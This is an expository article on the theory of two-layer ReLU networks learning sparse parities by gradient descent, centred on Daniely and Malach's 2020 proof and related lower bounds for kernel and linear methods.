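# How Two-Layer ReLU Networks Learn Sparse Parities by Gradient Descent, and What This Says about Gradual Learning

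## The parity problem and the network that learns it

A sparse parity is a yes-or-no label that depends on whether the number of 1s among a few hidden input bits is odd or even. The input might have 50 bits, only three of which affect the label. The learner must work out from labeled examples which three matter and how they combine. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a small neural network can do this by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to lower the error. Their proof holds for inputs in which the relevant bits agree with each other unusually often. On such inputs, the network first puts its weight on the relevant bits, because each is correlated with the label, and then combines them into the parity. They also proved that no method using a fixed set of features can do the same efficiently.

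The first half of that result attracted attention because of the second half. Theorists had already proved that neural networks can learn many kinds of target, but according to Daniely and Malach, nearly all of those proofs covered targets that a linear classifier could also learn after some fixed transformation of the input. The only exception they knew of was a single neuron. The proofs did not explain why neural networks do much better than such classifiers in practice.

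### Parity on uniform inputs

The mathematics is simplest if each bit is +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. An input is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and the label y is the product of the k bits in a hidden set A. The product is −1 exactly when an odd number of those bits are −1. The k bits in A are called the relevant coordinates, and the other n − k are called irrelevant. "Sparse" means that k is much smaller than n.

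Suppose that all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, which is what "uniform inputs" means. For k = 3 the relevant bits have eight patterns:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | sum s | label y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

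In the four rows where x₁ is +1, the label is +1 twice and −1 twice, so x₁ alone doesn't help predict it. The same is true of x₂ and x₃. Pairs don't help either. For example, x₁ and x₂ are both +1 in two rows, and those rows have opposite labels.

Any function of the input that leaves out at least one relevant bit is uncorrelated with the label. Flipping that bit reverses the label but leaves the function unchanged, so over all inputs the agreements and disagreements cancel. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* gives this as the reason uniform parities are so hard for neural networks, since a successful learner has to identify all the relevant variables and no strict subset of them gives any information about the label.

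Two different parities are also uncorrelated. If the true set is {1, 2, 3} and the guess is {1, 2, 4}, the product of the two parities is x₃x₄, since x₁ and x₂ each appear twice and cancel. That product is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest. A guess with two of the three bits right is therefore correct exactly 50% of the time, the same as a guess with none right, so someone searching through candidate sets can't tell when they are close.

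Parity is not hard in itself. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post on why gradient methods fail at parity, explains how to solve it with undergraduate algebra. If the bits are again written as 0 or 1, and n unknowns record which bits belong to the hidden set, each example is a linear equation in those unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With 2n random examples, the equations almost certainly have one solution. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, finds it in a number of steps that grows no faster than the cube of n. This works for a hidden set of any size, but it needs correct labels, because a few wrong ones make the equations contradict each other. Brute force can also solve a sparse parity. A computer can check all 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50 against a handful of examples, but the number of choices grows quickly, reaching about 8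 trillion for five bits out of 1,000.

So the difficulty comes from the learning method. Gaussian elimination works exactly on individual examples, while gradient descent works with averages over many examples. The statistical-query bound is a proven lower limit on the resources needed by methods restricted to approximate averages. "Learning" also requires one procedure that works whichever set is hidden, because for any single known set, as the forum post points out, one could start the network at the right answer.

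### The network and one of its gradients

A two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each term is a hidden unit. Unit j takes a weighted sum of the inputs using its first-layer weights wⱼ, adds a bias bⱼ, and outputs the result if it is positive. The output weights aⱼ then combine the units. The sign of f(x) is the network's prediction. Daniely and Malach's theorem uses a slight variant, in which the ReLU stops rising at 6 and the input bits are ±1/√n.

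Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The hinge loss on one example is max(1 − y·f(x), 0), which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The correlation loss is −y·f(x). It decreases without limit as outputs with the right sign grow, so it is poorly suited to a whole training run, but its gradient is easier to analyse.

The hinge loss is never smaller than 1 − y·f(x), so its average is at least 1 minus the average of y·f(x). If f is uncorrelated with the label, the average loss is at least 1, and a network that outputs 0 for every input achieves exactly 1. So on uniform inputs, a network that ignores even one relevant bit cannot have a lower average loss than one that always outputs 0.

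Now take one first-layer weight, wⱼᵢ, which connects input bit i to unit j. By the chain rule, its effect on the loss is a product of four factors: the slope of the loss with respect to the output, the output weight aⱼ, the slope of the ReLU, and the input bit xᵢ. The ReLU's slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The slope of the loss normally differs from one example to the next. But if the network's output is zero everywhere, that slope is −y on every example, for both losses. The gradient is then

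−aⱼ × average of [ y · xᵢ · (1 if unit j is on, 0 if it is off) ].

Apart from the factor −aⱼ, this is the average of label times input bit over the examples that switch the unit on, multiplied by the fraction of examples that do so. Gradient descent moves each weight against the gradient, so it increases the unit's weights on bits that agree with the label while the unit is on if aⱼ is positive, and decreases them if aⱼ is negative.

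One can easily make the network's initial output zero by creating the units in pairs with the same first-layer weights and bias but opposite output weights, so that each pair cancels. Daniely and Malach's proof relies on a symmetric start with zero output, which Malach, Kamath and colleagues call "unbiased" in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021).

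If a unit is on for every input, the average above is the correlation between bit i and the label. A single step of gradient descent then separates the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones, provided the input distribution makes only the relevant bits correlated with the label. On uniform inputs, all these correlations are zero when k is 2 or more, so any signal has to come from the unit being on for some inputs and off for others.

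For example, let the hidden set be {1, 2, 3}, and take a unit that is on only when x₁ and x₂ are both +1, which happens for a quarter of the inputs. On those inputs the label equals x₃. If we count inputs where the unit is off as zero, the average of y·x₃ is therefore 1/4, while the averages for x₁, x₂ and every irrelevant bit are zero. So when a unit already depends on two of the relevant bits, the gradient changes only its input weight on the third. But a randomly initialised unit with 50 inputs depends only weakly on any particular pair, so the change is small. The formula also describes the population gradient, which is the average over the whole input distribution. A batch of m examples estimates that average with an error of roughly 1/√m, so detecting a weak signal requires a large m.

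Researchers still use this set-up with few changes. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a way to speed up slow training and tests it on a two-layer ReLU network with hinge loss, using parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) trains a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on fresh examples at every step.

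### Turning a sum into a parity

The table also shows what the trained network has to compute. The label depends on the relevant bits only through their sum s. As s goes through −3, −1, 1 and 3, the label goes −1, +1, −1, +1. A single threshold on s cannot reproduce that pattern, but a zigzag can:

g(s) = −1 + ReLU(s + 3) − 2·ReLU(s + 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 1).

At s = −3, all three ReLU terms are zero and g is −1. The first term then raises g with slope 1, reaching +1 at s = −1. There the second term becomes active and changes the slope to −1, so g falls back to −1 at s = 1. The third term then returns the slope to 1, and g(3) = −1 + 6 − 8 + 4 = +1.

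Each ReLU term is one hidden unit. All three units have the same first-layer weights, 1 on every relevant bit and 0 on every irrelevant one. They differ only in their biases (3, 1 and −1) and output weights. A fourth unit with no input weights and a bias of 1 can supply the constant. For general k, the sum takes k + 1 values with alternating labels, and k ReLU terms plus a constant are enough for any n.

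The network therefore has to find the bits to sum and then build a piecewise-linear function of that sum. In Daniely and Malach's proof, the bends in this function come from units with different multipliers. After the first gradient step, the useful units compute approximately ReLU(τs + b), where τ differs from unit to unit. Each unit bends at s = −b/τ, so varying the multipliers spreads out the bends, as varying the biases would. The multipliers vary because the first step changes each unit's weights in proportion to its output weight aⱼ, which starts out random. Once the bends are in place, choosing the output weights is an ordinary linear classification problem, which gradient descent solves reliably.

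Malach and colleagues built an artificial model with one weight per input bit that makes the split explicit. While the weights are near zero, the model outputs, in effect, a weighted sum of the bits. Once some weights pass a threshold, it outputs the product of the corresponding bits instead. On inputs where a linear predictor does slightly better than guessing, gradient descent uses that advantage to select the right bits, and the same weights then give the exact parity. This is an existence proof and gives little evidence about ordinary networks, because they wrote the second stage into the model by hand.

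Finding the relevant bits is harder than representing their parity. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) compares what each requires for uniform inputs, using tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, instead of ReLUs. Once the bits are known, a number of units proportional to k can represent their parity. To find the bits using gradients of fixed precision, a network must start with a far more varied collection of units, and for a fixed k above 2, the variety needed grows as a power of n.

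### Linear methods and feature learning

A linear method uses features of the input that are fixed before it sees any data, and learns only how to weight them. Kernel methods do this, and so do random-feature methods, which keep a network's first layer at its random initial weights and train only the output weights. A network can also behave this way when all its weights train. In the tangent-kernel regime, the weights move so little that a first-order approximation around their starting values describes the network well, and that approximation is linear in the weights.

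A linear method can represent a sparse parity if its fixed list of features includes the right product of bits. Since the list is chosen before training, it would need to include roughly all the possible products, about 8 trillion for five bits out of 1,000. A network that changes its first-layer weights can instead build the few units it needs from the data. This is called feature learning, and for parity it means that the first-layer weights grow on the relevant coordinates relative to the irrelevant ones.

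### Three senses of "gradual"

People who say that deep networks learn gradually can mean at least three things, and parity pulls them apart.

In one view of gradual learning, the network improves through partial solutions, each of which lowers the loss. *The subset parity learning problem* argues for a similar view. It attributes the failure of gradient methods on parity to a "lack of incremental pathways", and suggests that a learnable algorithm has to combine simpler pieces, each of which reduces the loss and can be found without exponential luck. The post presents this as an idea that the parity result supports, not as a theorem, and its impossibility result concerns hidden sets of any size, typically about half the bits. Sparse parities are a harder test for this view. When the number of relevant bits, k, is fixed, gradient descent needs only polynomially many steps, even though on uniform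 inputs no function that omits a relevant bit lowers the loss.

Learning can also be gradual in the weights while the loss stays flat. Singh and colleagues describe earlier work on uniform parity as showing that gradient descent slowly amplifies the relevant coordinates during a long plateau in observable performance. Accuracy would stay flat for most of training and then jump.

In the last sense, the function that the network computes may start simple and become more complex. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, cites a 2019 finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch, learn functions of increasing complexity, beginning with a linear one. However, researchers do not agree on what "simple" means. Paren lists definitions based on the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary, low frequency,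 how few parameters a model needs, how easily a linear probe can read the feature from an untrained network, dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input, and the length of the shortest description. Paren expects these measures to agree closely in practice, except on carefully constructed functions.

Sparse parity is very simple in two senses. Naming three bits out of 50 takes only about 15 binary digits, and the label depends on a single number, the sum of those three bits. But on uniform data, the output of a linear probe on the raw input has no correlation with the label. For functions of bits, one workable measure of complexity is how many bits a function multiplies together, with single bits simplest, then pairs, then triples. A network could learn a target such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ in that order, starting with the single bit. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no lower-order terms,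 so a network has nothing simpler to learn first unless the label correlates with single bits under the input distribution.

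## Daniely and Malach's proof for inputs in which the relevant bits agree

Daniely and Malach mix two kinds of example in equal parts. In one half of the data, every bit is uniform. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and only the irrelevant bits vary freely. The label is always the product of the relevant bits, and k is odd. An odd number of −1s multiply to −1, so in the second half the label equals each relevant bit. If k were even, every label in that half would be +1, and no single bit would help to predict it.

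For a relevant bit, the product of the label and the bit averages 1 in the agreeing half and 0 in the uniform half. So each relevant bit has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, and each irrelevant bit has a correlation of 0. Daniely and Malach chose the inputs to create this difference. They write that uniform inputs would be more natural, but that parity on uniform inputs is hard for gradient-based algorithms, so they needed an "easier" distribution.

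### Why finding the bits is not enough

With three relevant bits, each of the two patterns in which the bits agree has probability 5/16, and each of the other six has probability 1/16. The table shows the fraction of examples, in sixteenths, that each of three simple predictors gets right.

| sum s | label | share of examples | x₁ is right | sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is right | sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is right |
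|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −3 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| total | | 16 | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) | 14 (87.5%) |

Taking the sign of the sum of the three bits is less accurate than using one bit alone, because the majority is always wrong when the bits disagree. Subtracting one of the bits instead of adding it raises the accuracy to 87.5%, and no linear threshold on these bits can do better. If x₁ is fixed at +1, the label is the product of x₂ and x₃, and no threshold gets all four patterns right. The same is true when x₁ is −1, so any threshold is wrong on at least two patterns, each with a probability of at least 1/16.

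A learner that has found the right bits therefore still needs something nonlinear to get the last eighth of the examples right. The shortfall is clearer in the hinge loss. On the uniform half, a linear function of the bits is uncorrelated with the parity, so its average loss there is at least 1, and its overall loss is at least 1/2. The single bit x₁ achieves 1/2, and the threshold that is right 87.5% of the time has no lower loss.

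### The first gradient step

The network has 2q hidden units, created in pairs. Each first-layer weight starts at −1, 0 or 1 at random, each bias has size 1/(8k), and each output weight aⱼ is a random number between −n/k and n/k. The two units in a pair have opposite output weights, which are meant to make them cancel. As printed, the paper also reverses the signs of the second unit's first-layer weights and bias, which would stop them from cancelling. This looks like a slip, since the proof uses an output of exactly zero. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), a later study of parity on uniform inputs, gives both units the same first-layer weights and bias, so the output is zero.

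The training objective also includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that pulls them toward zero. In the first step the learning rate is 1 and the decay coefficient is 1/2. The derivative of w²/2 is w, so the penalty subtracts from each weight exactly its own value. The initial weights disappear, and only the negative gradient remains:

new wⱼᵢ = aⱼ × average of [ y · xᵢ · (1 if unit j was on, 0 if it was off) ].

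The old weights now matter only because they determined which examples switched the unit on.

For a relevant bit, that hardly changes the average, because whether the unit is on is almost independent of the relevant bits. The inputs are ±1/√n, so the k relevant bits together can shift a unit's weighted sum by at most k/√n, which is tiny compared with the spread caused by the other bits. The average is therefore roughly the correlation of 1/2, times the fraction of examples that switch the unit on, divided by √n. All k relevant weights end up near the same value, which is proportional to aⱼ.

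For an irrelevant bit, the average should be close to zero, and the proof handles the two halves of the data separately. Suppose that the unit's initial weights on the relevant bits add up to zero, as 1, −1 and 0 do. In the agreeing half, switching all the relevant bits from +1 to −1 then doesn't change the unit's weighted sum, so the unit is on in both cases or off in both. The label does flip, so the two cases' contributions to the average cancel exactly.

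In the uniform half, the average is the correlation between the hidden parity and the product of the irrelevant bit and the unit's on/off state. This product does not depend on the hidden set. By Parseval's identity, its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1, so it can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. Because the initial weights are random, the hidden parity is very unlikely to be one of those few.

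Daniely and Malach prove that a random unit meets all the conditions with probability at least 1/(14√k), or about one in 37 when k is 7. This estimate is cautious, since seven random weights from −1, 0 and 1 add up to zero about 18% of the time. Most of the difference comes from choices that keep the other steps of the proof simple. In these "good" units, the weights on irrelevant bits are at most a constant divided by n − 1, and the bias has barely moved.

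This step is why the theorem requires k to be at least 7. The output weight aⱼ, which can be as large as n/k, multiplies both the signal and the leftover correlation with irrelevant bits. The proof bounds that leftover correlation by roughly n^(1−k/2). After multiplication by n, the bound falls to the order of 1/n only if k is at least 6, and k must be odd, so the smallest allowed value is 7. The theorem therefore doesn't cover k = 3, the easiest case to picture.

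After the step, the first-layer weights of all good units point in nearly the same direction, with equal weight on every relevant bit, and differ mainly in their multipliers. Similarly, *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) finds that, in networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, one gradient step adds essentially a single direction to the first layer. That step cannot find directions along which the target has no linear component, and adding more than one direction takes a second step. Parity has no linear component on uniform inputs, but it has one on the agreeing half of the data, which the first step finds.

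### From the bits to the parity

Each good unit now computes approximately ReLU(τs + b), and building the zigzag requires units that bend close to each of the k + 1 possible values of the sum s. The initial output weights, and therefore the multipliers τ, cover a wide range, so some units bend in the right places, but few are accurate enough. For any given value of s, the proof guarantees that a unit is usable with probability at least 1/(1120·k^3.5), which is about one in a million when k is 7.

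This is why the network must be so wide. If δ is the allowed probability of failure, the proof as written requires 2·1120²·k⁷·log((k + 1)/δ) pairs of units, which is more than two trillion when k = 7.

There is another slip at this point. The coefficients that the appendix gives for combining the units do not produce the parity. For k = 3 they give 3 at s = 1, where the label is −1. But the same kinds of unit can produce

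3s − 2·ReLU(1 + s) + 2·ReLU(1 − s),

which has the right value at all four sums, and for every odd k a correct combination exists with coefficients no larger than 2. The theorem is unaffected.

The proof must still show that gradient descent finds such a combination. From the second step on, the learning rate drops to k²/(T√q), where T is the number of steps, so all the remaining learning rates add up to only k²/√q. The first step has also shrunk the output weights, which multiply every gradient in the first layer, to at most k/√n. The first layer therefore stays close to where the first step left it.

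With the first layer almost frozen, the loss is a convex function of the output weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. A standard bound for gradient descent on convex functions then guarantees that the average loss over the run is at most that of the best fixed output weights plus some small terms. From the second step on, the network is in effect a linear method with features that came from the data.

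The full theorem covers odd k between 7 and a constant times n^(1/10), and networks in which q is at least a constant times k⁷ log(k/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ over the random initialization, there is some step, among the first T or so, at which the hinge loss is at most a constant times

k¹⁰/q + k⁸/√q + qk/√n + k²√q/T.

The error rate is never larger than the hinge loss, so the same bound applies to it. Widening the network reduces the first two terms but increases the third, which only a large n can offset. Longer training reduces the fourth. If n is large enough, a network can reach any target loss with a width and number of steps that are polynomial in k and the inverse of the target, and neither has to grow with n. The bound holds at some step of the run, not necessarily the last, because the proof bounds only the average over steps.

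### Linear methods on the same inputs

The companion theorem concerns linear methods. Take any N features of the input, fixed in advance, with values between −1 and 1, and allow any weighted sum of them whose weight vector has length at most B. If k is at most n/16, there is a hidden set for which every such sum has a hinge loss of at least

1/2 − √N·B / (2ᵏ·√2).

A linear method can therefore get a loss well below 1/2 for every hidden set only if the number of its features or the size of its weights grows exponentially with k.

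This follows from applying Parseval's identity to the uniform half of the data. There are C(n,k) possible parities, one for each way to choose k bits out of n, and a fixed feature's squared correlations with them add up to at most 1. So for a typical hidden set, the squared correlations of all N features with the label add up to at most N/C(n,k). A weighted sum of the features, with a weight vector of length B, then has a correlation with the label of at most about B·√(N/C(n,k)). Since the hinge loss is at least 1 minus that correlation, the loss on the uniform half stays close to 1. The same identity helped the network in the first gradient step, where it meant that the uniform half did not disturb the irrelevant weights.

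*When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) bases a general method on this average squared correlation. The paper shows that when the correlation is small for every bounded function, linear methods cannot approximate the targets and gradient descent cannot learn them. On uniform inputs alone, the network would therefore face the same obstacle as linear methods. It overcomes this obstacle because half of the inputs are drawn so that the relevant bits agree.

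Daniely and Malach prove their bound by a longer argument, which goes through the gradient at zero weights and replaces C(n,k) with a much smaller quantity that depends only on k. This weakens the bound considerably. At k = 7, their stated bound is above zero only while N·B² is below 8,192, and the network theorem needs far more input bits than that. The bound therefore doesn't limit even a linear method that uses just the raw bits, with weights of length 1. So, as stated, the two theorems separate networks from linear methods only when k grows along with n. The shorter argument above avoids this problem because it keeps C(n,k). For 7 relevant bits out of 1,000, its bound stays above zero until N·B² reaches about 2 × 10¹⁷.

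Barak and colleagues state a bound of this stronger kind for fully uniform inputs. Suppose a method has D features that form a vector of length at most 1 on every input, and a weight vector of length at most R. If D·R² is less than ε²·C(n,k), then the hinge loss is above 1 − ε for some hidden set. With 3 relevant bits out of 50, for example, D·R² must be at least 4,900 for the method to reach a loss of 1/2 on every hidden set. They also state the bound for the error rate, but that version cannot hold as printed, because either a predictor or its negative is right at least half the time. The theorem is meant to show that small networks which learn parity must have left the tangent-kernel regime, where the number of features is the number of parameters.

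Both bounds assume a limit on the size of the weights, so they might not hold for a linear method with enormous weights. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) removes this limit for kernel methods by measuring squared error instead of hinge loss. After training on m examples, a kernel method outputs a weighted sum of m functions, one for each example, so its possible outputs lie in a space of at most m dimensions. The C(n,k) parities are perpendicular to one another, and a space of m dimensions can capture, on average, no more than a fraction m/C(n,k) of each. To guarantee a mean squared error of ε on every k-sparse parity, the method therefore needs at least (1 − ε)·C(n,k) examples. For 3 bits out of 50 and an error of 0.1, that is 17,640 examples.

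Hsu's bound still holds if the learner may choose its training inputs, provided it chooses them all before seeing any labels. Other algorithms can need far fewer examples when given that freedom. Hsu cites a 2007 result by Feldman in which the number of examples grows only polynomially with k and the logarithm of n. Hsu bases the argument for the bound largely on a lower bound that Barron published in 1993.

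The theorem rules out a low hinge loss, which requires confident correct answers on nearly every example. None of the valid bounds concerns the error rate, and the difference between hinge loss and error rate is large for Daniely and Malach's inputs. A linear method that uses only one relevant bit is right 75% of the time for any odd k. For k = 7, a threshold on the seven relevant bits with one sign reversed is right about 83% of the time.

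Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, explain why a similar theorem about error rates would be hard to prove. They obtained strong lower bounds on the number of features for squared error. But they also showed that proving that the number must grow faster than any polynomial to achieve a low error rate, for an explicit class of targets, would imply a new lower bound on the size of certain two-layer circuits of threshold gates, which was a long-standing open problem in complexity theory. For hinge loss, they left open whether a comparable bound on the number of features holds without any limit on the weights. "No linear method can learn these parities" is therefore shorthand for a statement about particular losses and, for hinge loss, bounded weights.

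*A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) proves the lower bound for a more general family of data distributions. It also extends the bound to shift-invariant kernels, which depend only on the difference between two inputs, by approximating each kernel with a polynomial number of random features.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

In the same 2020 paper, Daniely and Malach tested the gap between networks and linear methods on images. They placed randomly chosen handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset side by side in a strip, and trained models to predict whether the sum of the digits was odd or even. The network had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units. They compared it with three linear models:

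- random ReLU features, in which the first layer of 512 units stays at its random starting values;
- 512 random features that approximate a Gaussian kernel;
- a network of the same architecture held in the tangent-kernel regime.

To keep the third model in that regime, they split each ReLU into a weighted sum and an on/off gate, and held the gates fixed throughout training. They trained all the models for 20 passes over the data with the same optimizer.

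With one digit in the strip, all four models performed similarly, with the ordinary network slightly ahead. With three digits, the ordinary network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the linear models did barely better than guessing. The tangent-kernel comparison is the most informative because that model has as many trainable weights as the ordinary network, so its failure can't be due to a shortage of parameters. The random-feature models had only 512 features each, and the experiment doesn't show how much adding more would have helped.

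The experiment is a poor test of the theorem's mechanism, though, for two reasons. First, it has no equivalent of the half of the theorem's inputs in which the relevant bits agree. About half of MNIST's digits are odd and the digits in a strip are chosen independently, so the parity of any one digit is almost useless for predicting the parity of the sum. The network has to learn to recognise digits and combine the results without the linear hint on which the proof depends. Second, every digit in the strip matters, so the network does not have to find a few relevant digits among many irrelevant ones. If anything, the result suggests that networks can learn parities under less favourable conditions than the theorem assumes, which Barak and colleagues confirmed in 2022 for small sparse parities on uniform bits.

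### How much the conditions matter

The most serious objection is that the input distribution, as Barak and colleagues put it, "leaks information about the label". One could exploit this leak without a neural network. With 1,000 input bits, counting how often each bit agrees with the label over a few hundred examples would reveal the relevant ones.

One could even find the relevant bits without labels, because two relevant bits agree in 75% of examples and any other pair agrees in 50%. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, would return the sum of the relevant bits.

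This weakens the comparison with linear methods. The lower bound assumes that the features are fixed before the method sees any data, including unlabeled inputs. A reviewer of Daniely and Malach's paper noted that a fixed embedding has no chance because it "cannot depend on the distribution". But someone could run principal component analysis on the inputs, build a few zigzag features from the result, and then train a linear classifier on them. That procedure would learn the parity easily, and the theorem does not exclude it. Unlabeled inputs don't help in this way when they are uniform, because their distribution is the same whichever set of bits is hidden. The bounds of Hsu and of Barak and colleagues are therefore more convincing, but Daniely and Malach's positive result does not apply to uniform inputs.

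The training procedure is also unusual. The output weights start at sizes up to n/k, far larger than in ordinary practice. The first step replaces the initial weights with the gradient, and the learning rate then drops sharply. The very favourable meta-review of Daniely and Malach's paper described the loss as "carefully regularized". Most networks learn over many small steps, and the proof does not show how features would form in that case.

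The theorem also uses the population gradient. If the gradient were estimated from a batch of examples, the large output weights would magnify the sampling errors on irrelevant bits. A rough calculation suggests that the signal is strong enough for a batch size proportional to n to work on most inputs when k is fixed, but the theorem does not establish this. The cap on the ReLU matters least, because at the start a unit's weighted sum typically has a size of about 0.8 and almost never comes near the cap of 6. The cap mainly keeps the later gradients bounded, which simplifies the proof.

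A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1, so the error bound is informative only when it falls below 1. If every unstated constant in the bound is 1, the second term requires q to exceed k¹⁶, and the third then requires n to exceed k³⁴. For k = 7, the smallest case that the theorem covers, this means about 5 × 10²⁸ input bits. Even for k = 3, which the theorem doesn't cover, the same calculation would give about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. These numbers reflect the slack in the proof rather than the difficulty of the task, but they mean that the theorem makes no prediction about any network that anyone could train.

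Daniely and Malach gave a classification problem in which ordinary gradient descent on both layers provably reaches a small hinge loss, while bounded linear methods with features fixed in advance need exponentially many features as k grows. They point out that earlier separations between networks and random features either concerned regression or showed only a polynomial gap, which meant an efficient linear method could still learn the task. In their proof, the network's advantage comes from one change in the first-layer weights, driven by correlations between single bits and the label.

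The proof is less direct evidence for gradual learning than its two stages suggest. On these inputs, a simpler partial solution that uses a single bit halves the loss from 1 to 1/2, but the proof does not show that the network passes through it. Right after the first step, every output weight is at most k/√n, so the size of the network's output is at most a constant times qk/√n. This is the third term of the error bound, which must be small for the theorem to be useful. The output is then close to zero and the loss is still close to 1, even though the first layer already singles out the relevant bits. The analysis of the later steps compares the network directly with the full parity and leaves open whether the network learns a linear predictor on the way.

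## Proofs for biased inputs and for training on easier examples first

Daniely and Malach gave the network a signal by making the relevant bits agree with each other, so those bits can be identified from the inputs without the labels. A milder change is to make each of the n bits, independently and equally, somewhat more likely to be +1 than −1. The input distribution then doesn't depend on which bits are relevant, so principal component analysis can no longer find them, but each relevant bit still correlates with the label.

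### What a tilt does to a parity

Suppose that every bit has mean m, so that it is +1 with probability (1 + m)/2. Write each bit as xᵢ = m + zᵢ, where zᵢ has mean zero. For three relevant bits, multiplying out gives

x₁x₂x₃ = m³ + m²(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + m(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃.

On uniform inputs, m is 0 and only the last term remains. On biased inputs, the parity also contains a constant term, single-bit terms and pair terms. At m = 0.5, the single-bit terms together account for one seventh of the label's variance, the pair terms together for three sevenths, and the triple term for three sevenths.

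The coefficient of z₁ at m = 0.5 is 0.25, and the variance of z₁ is 1 − m² = 0.75. The covariance of the label with x₁ is therefore 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. An irrelevant bit is independent of the label, so its covariance with the label is 0. For k relevant bits, the covariance of the label with each relevant bit is mᵏ⁻¹(1 − m²), which is 0 at m = 0 when k is at least 2.

The signal shrinks quickly as k grows unless the tilt grows too. With 20 relevant bits and m = 0.5, the covariance is about 0.0000014. The covariance is largest when m² = (k − 1)/(k + 1). For k = 20, this maximum is about 0.037, at m ≈ 0.95.

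The first gradient depends on the average of y·xᵢ, which differs from the covariance when the bits have a nonzero mean. For k = 3 and m = 0.5, that average is 0.25 for a relevant bit and 0.0625 for an irrelevant one. The irrelevant weights therefore also grow, a quarter as fast, and there are far more of them. A proof has to remove them, either with a threshold or with a loss that subtracts the averages first.

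### One step, then a threshold

Malach and colleagues used data in which a fraction α of the examples have independent bits of mean 1/2 and the rest are uniform. Their model is the artificial one described earlier, with one weight per input bit and a hand-built module that outputs the product of the bits whose weights exceed a threshold.

The single training step starts with all weights at zero and has size 2ᵏ/(αn). With exact gradients, it takes each relevant weight to 4/n and each irrelevant weight to 1/n. Errors of up to α/2ᵏ in the gradient move a weight by at most 1/n, so relevant weights end at 3/n or more and irrelevant ones at 2/n or less. The module's threshold lies between those values, and the squared loss is then exactly zero.

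Malach and colleagues also proved that, for some hidden set, any method with p features fixed in advance has a squared loss of at least 1/2 − α/2 − p/(2·C(n,k)). Always answering 0 gives a loss of 1/2, so if α is 0.01, a linear method of reasonable size improves on this by hardly more than 0.005. This is a much starker contrast than on Daniely and Malach's inputs, where a prediction from one bit is right 75% of the time. Because the input distribution is the same for every hidden set, the bound also holds for features designed for that distribution.

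The result depends on a step size chosen based on α and k, and on a module that can already multiply. The required precision also limits k. The number of examples needed to estimate the gradient grows with the square of 2ᵏ/α, so this number stays polynomial in n only while k is at most about log n.

The same paper contains a more general theorem relevant to gradual learning. Suppose a network starts with zero output, and gradient descent reliably reaches a low loss even though each gradient may be wrong by up to τ. Then the tangent kernel at the starting point, a linear method, must already do slightly better than always predicting 0. If the first gradient were smaller than τ, an estimate of zero would be within the permitted error at every step, and the weights might never move. So the first gradient must be at least τ, and a small step against it lowers the loss. For a small step, the network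 is almost linear in its weights, so the linear method achieves a similar reduction.

The guaranteed improvement is tiny, proportional to τ², and it need not be a recognisable partial solution. The theorem also fails for networks whose initial output is not zero. Malach and colleagues constructed a problem that gradient descent solves from a nonzero initial output, although no kernel of reasonable size has a useful advantage on it.

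In 2021 they checked that the effect does not depend on the hand-built module. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units learned parities of 7 bits out of 128 when α was above zero, while the bound implies that no kernel with as many features could do much better than guessing.

### Which directions a gradient can supply

Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, gave a more general account of what the first gradient contributes. For each unit, they average y·x over all examples, counting it as zero where the unit is off. A direction is a "gradient feature" if a randomly initialised unit has a reasonable chance of producing an average that points almost along it and is long enough to stand out from noise. They proved that a wide enough network reaches a loss close to that of the best network built only from such directions.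 The weights in both layers train throughout, while the biases stay fixed. Training uses finite batches of fresh examples instead of Daniely and Malach's population gradients.

Shi and colleagues applied this to a generalised parity problem. The relevant bits form r blocks of k bits each, with r and k odd, and the label is the sign of the sum of the r block parities. In some examples, all the bits of one block agree and the other blocks are zero. For each block, the direction that puts equal weight on all its bits is then a gradient feature, so the network has to find r directions instead of one. With a single block, the set-up includes Daniely and Malach's inputs.

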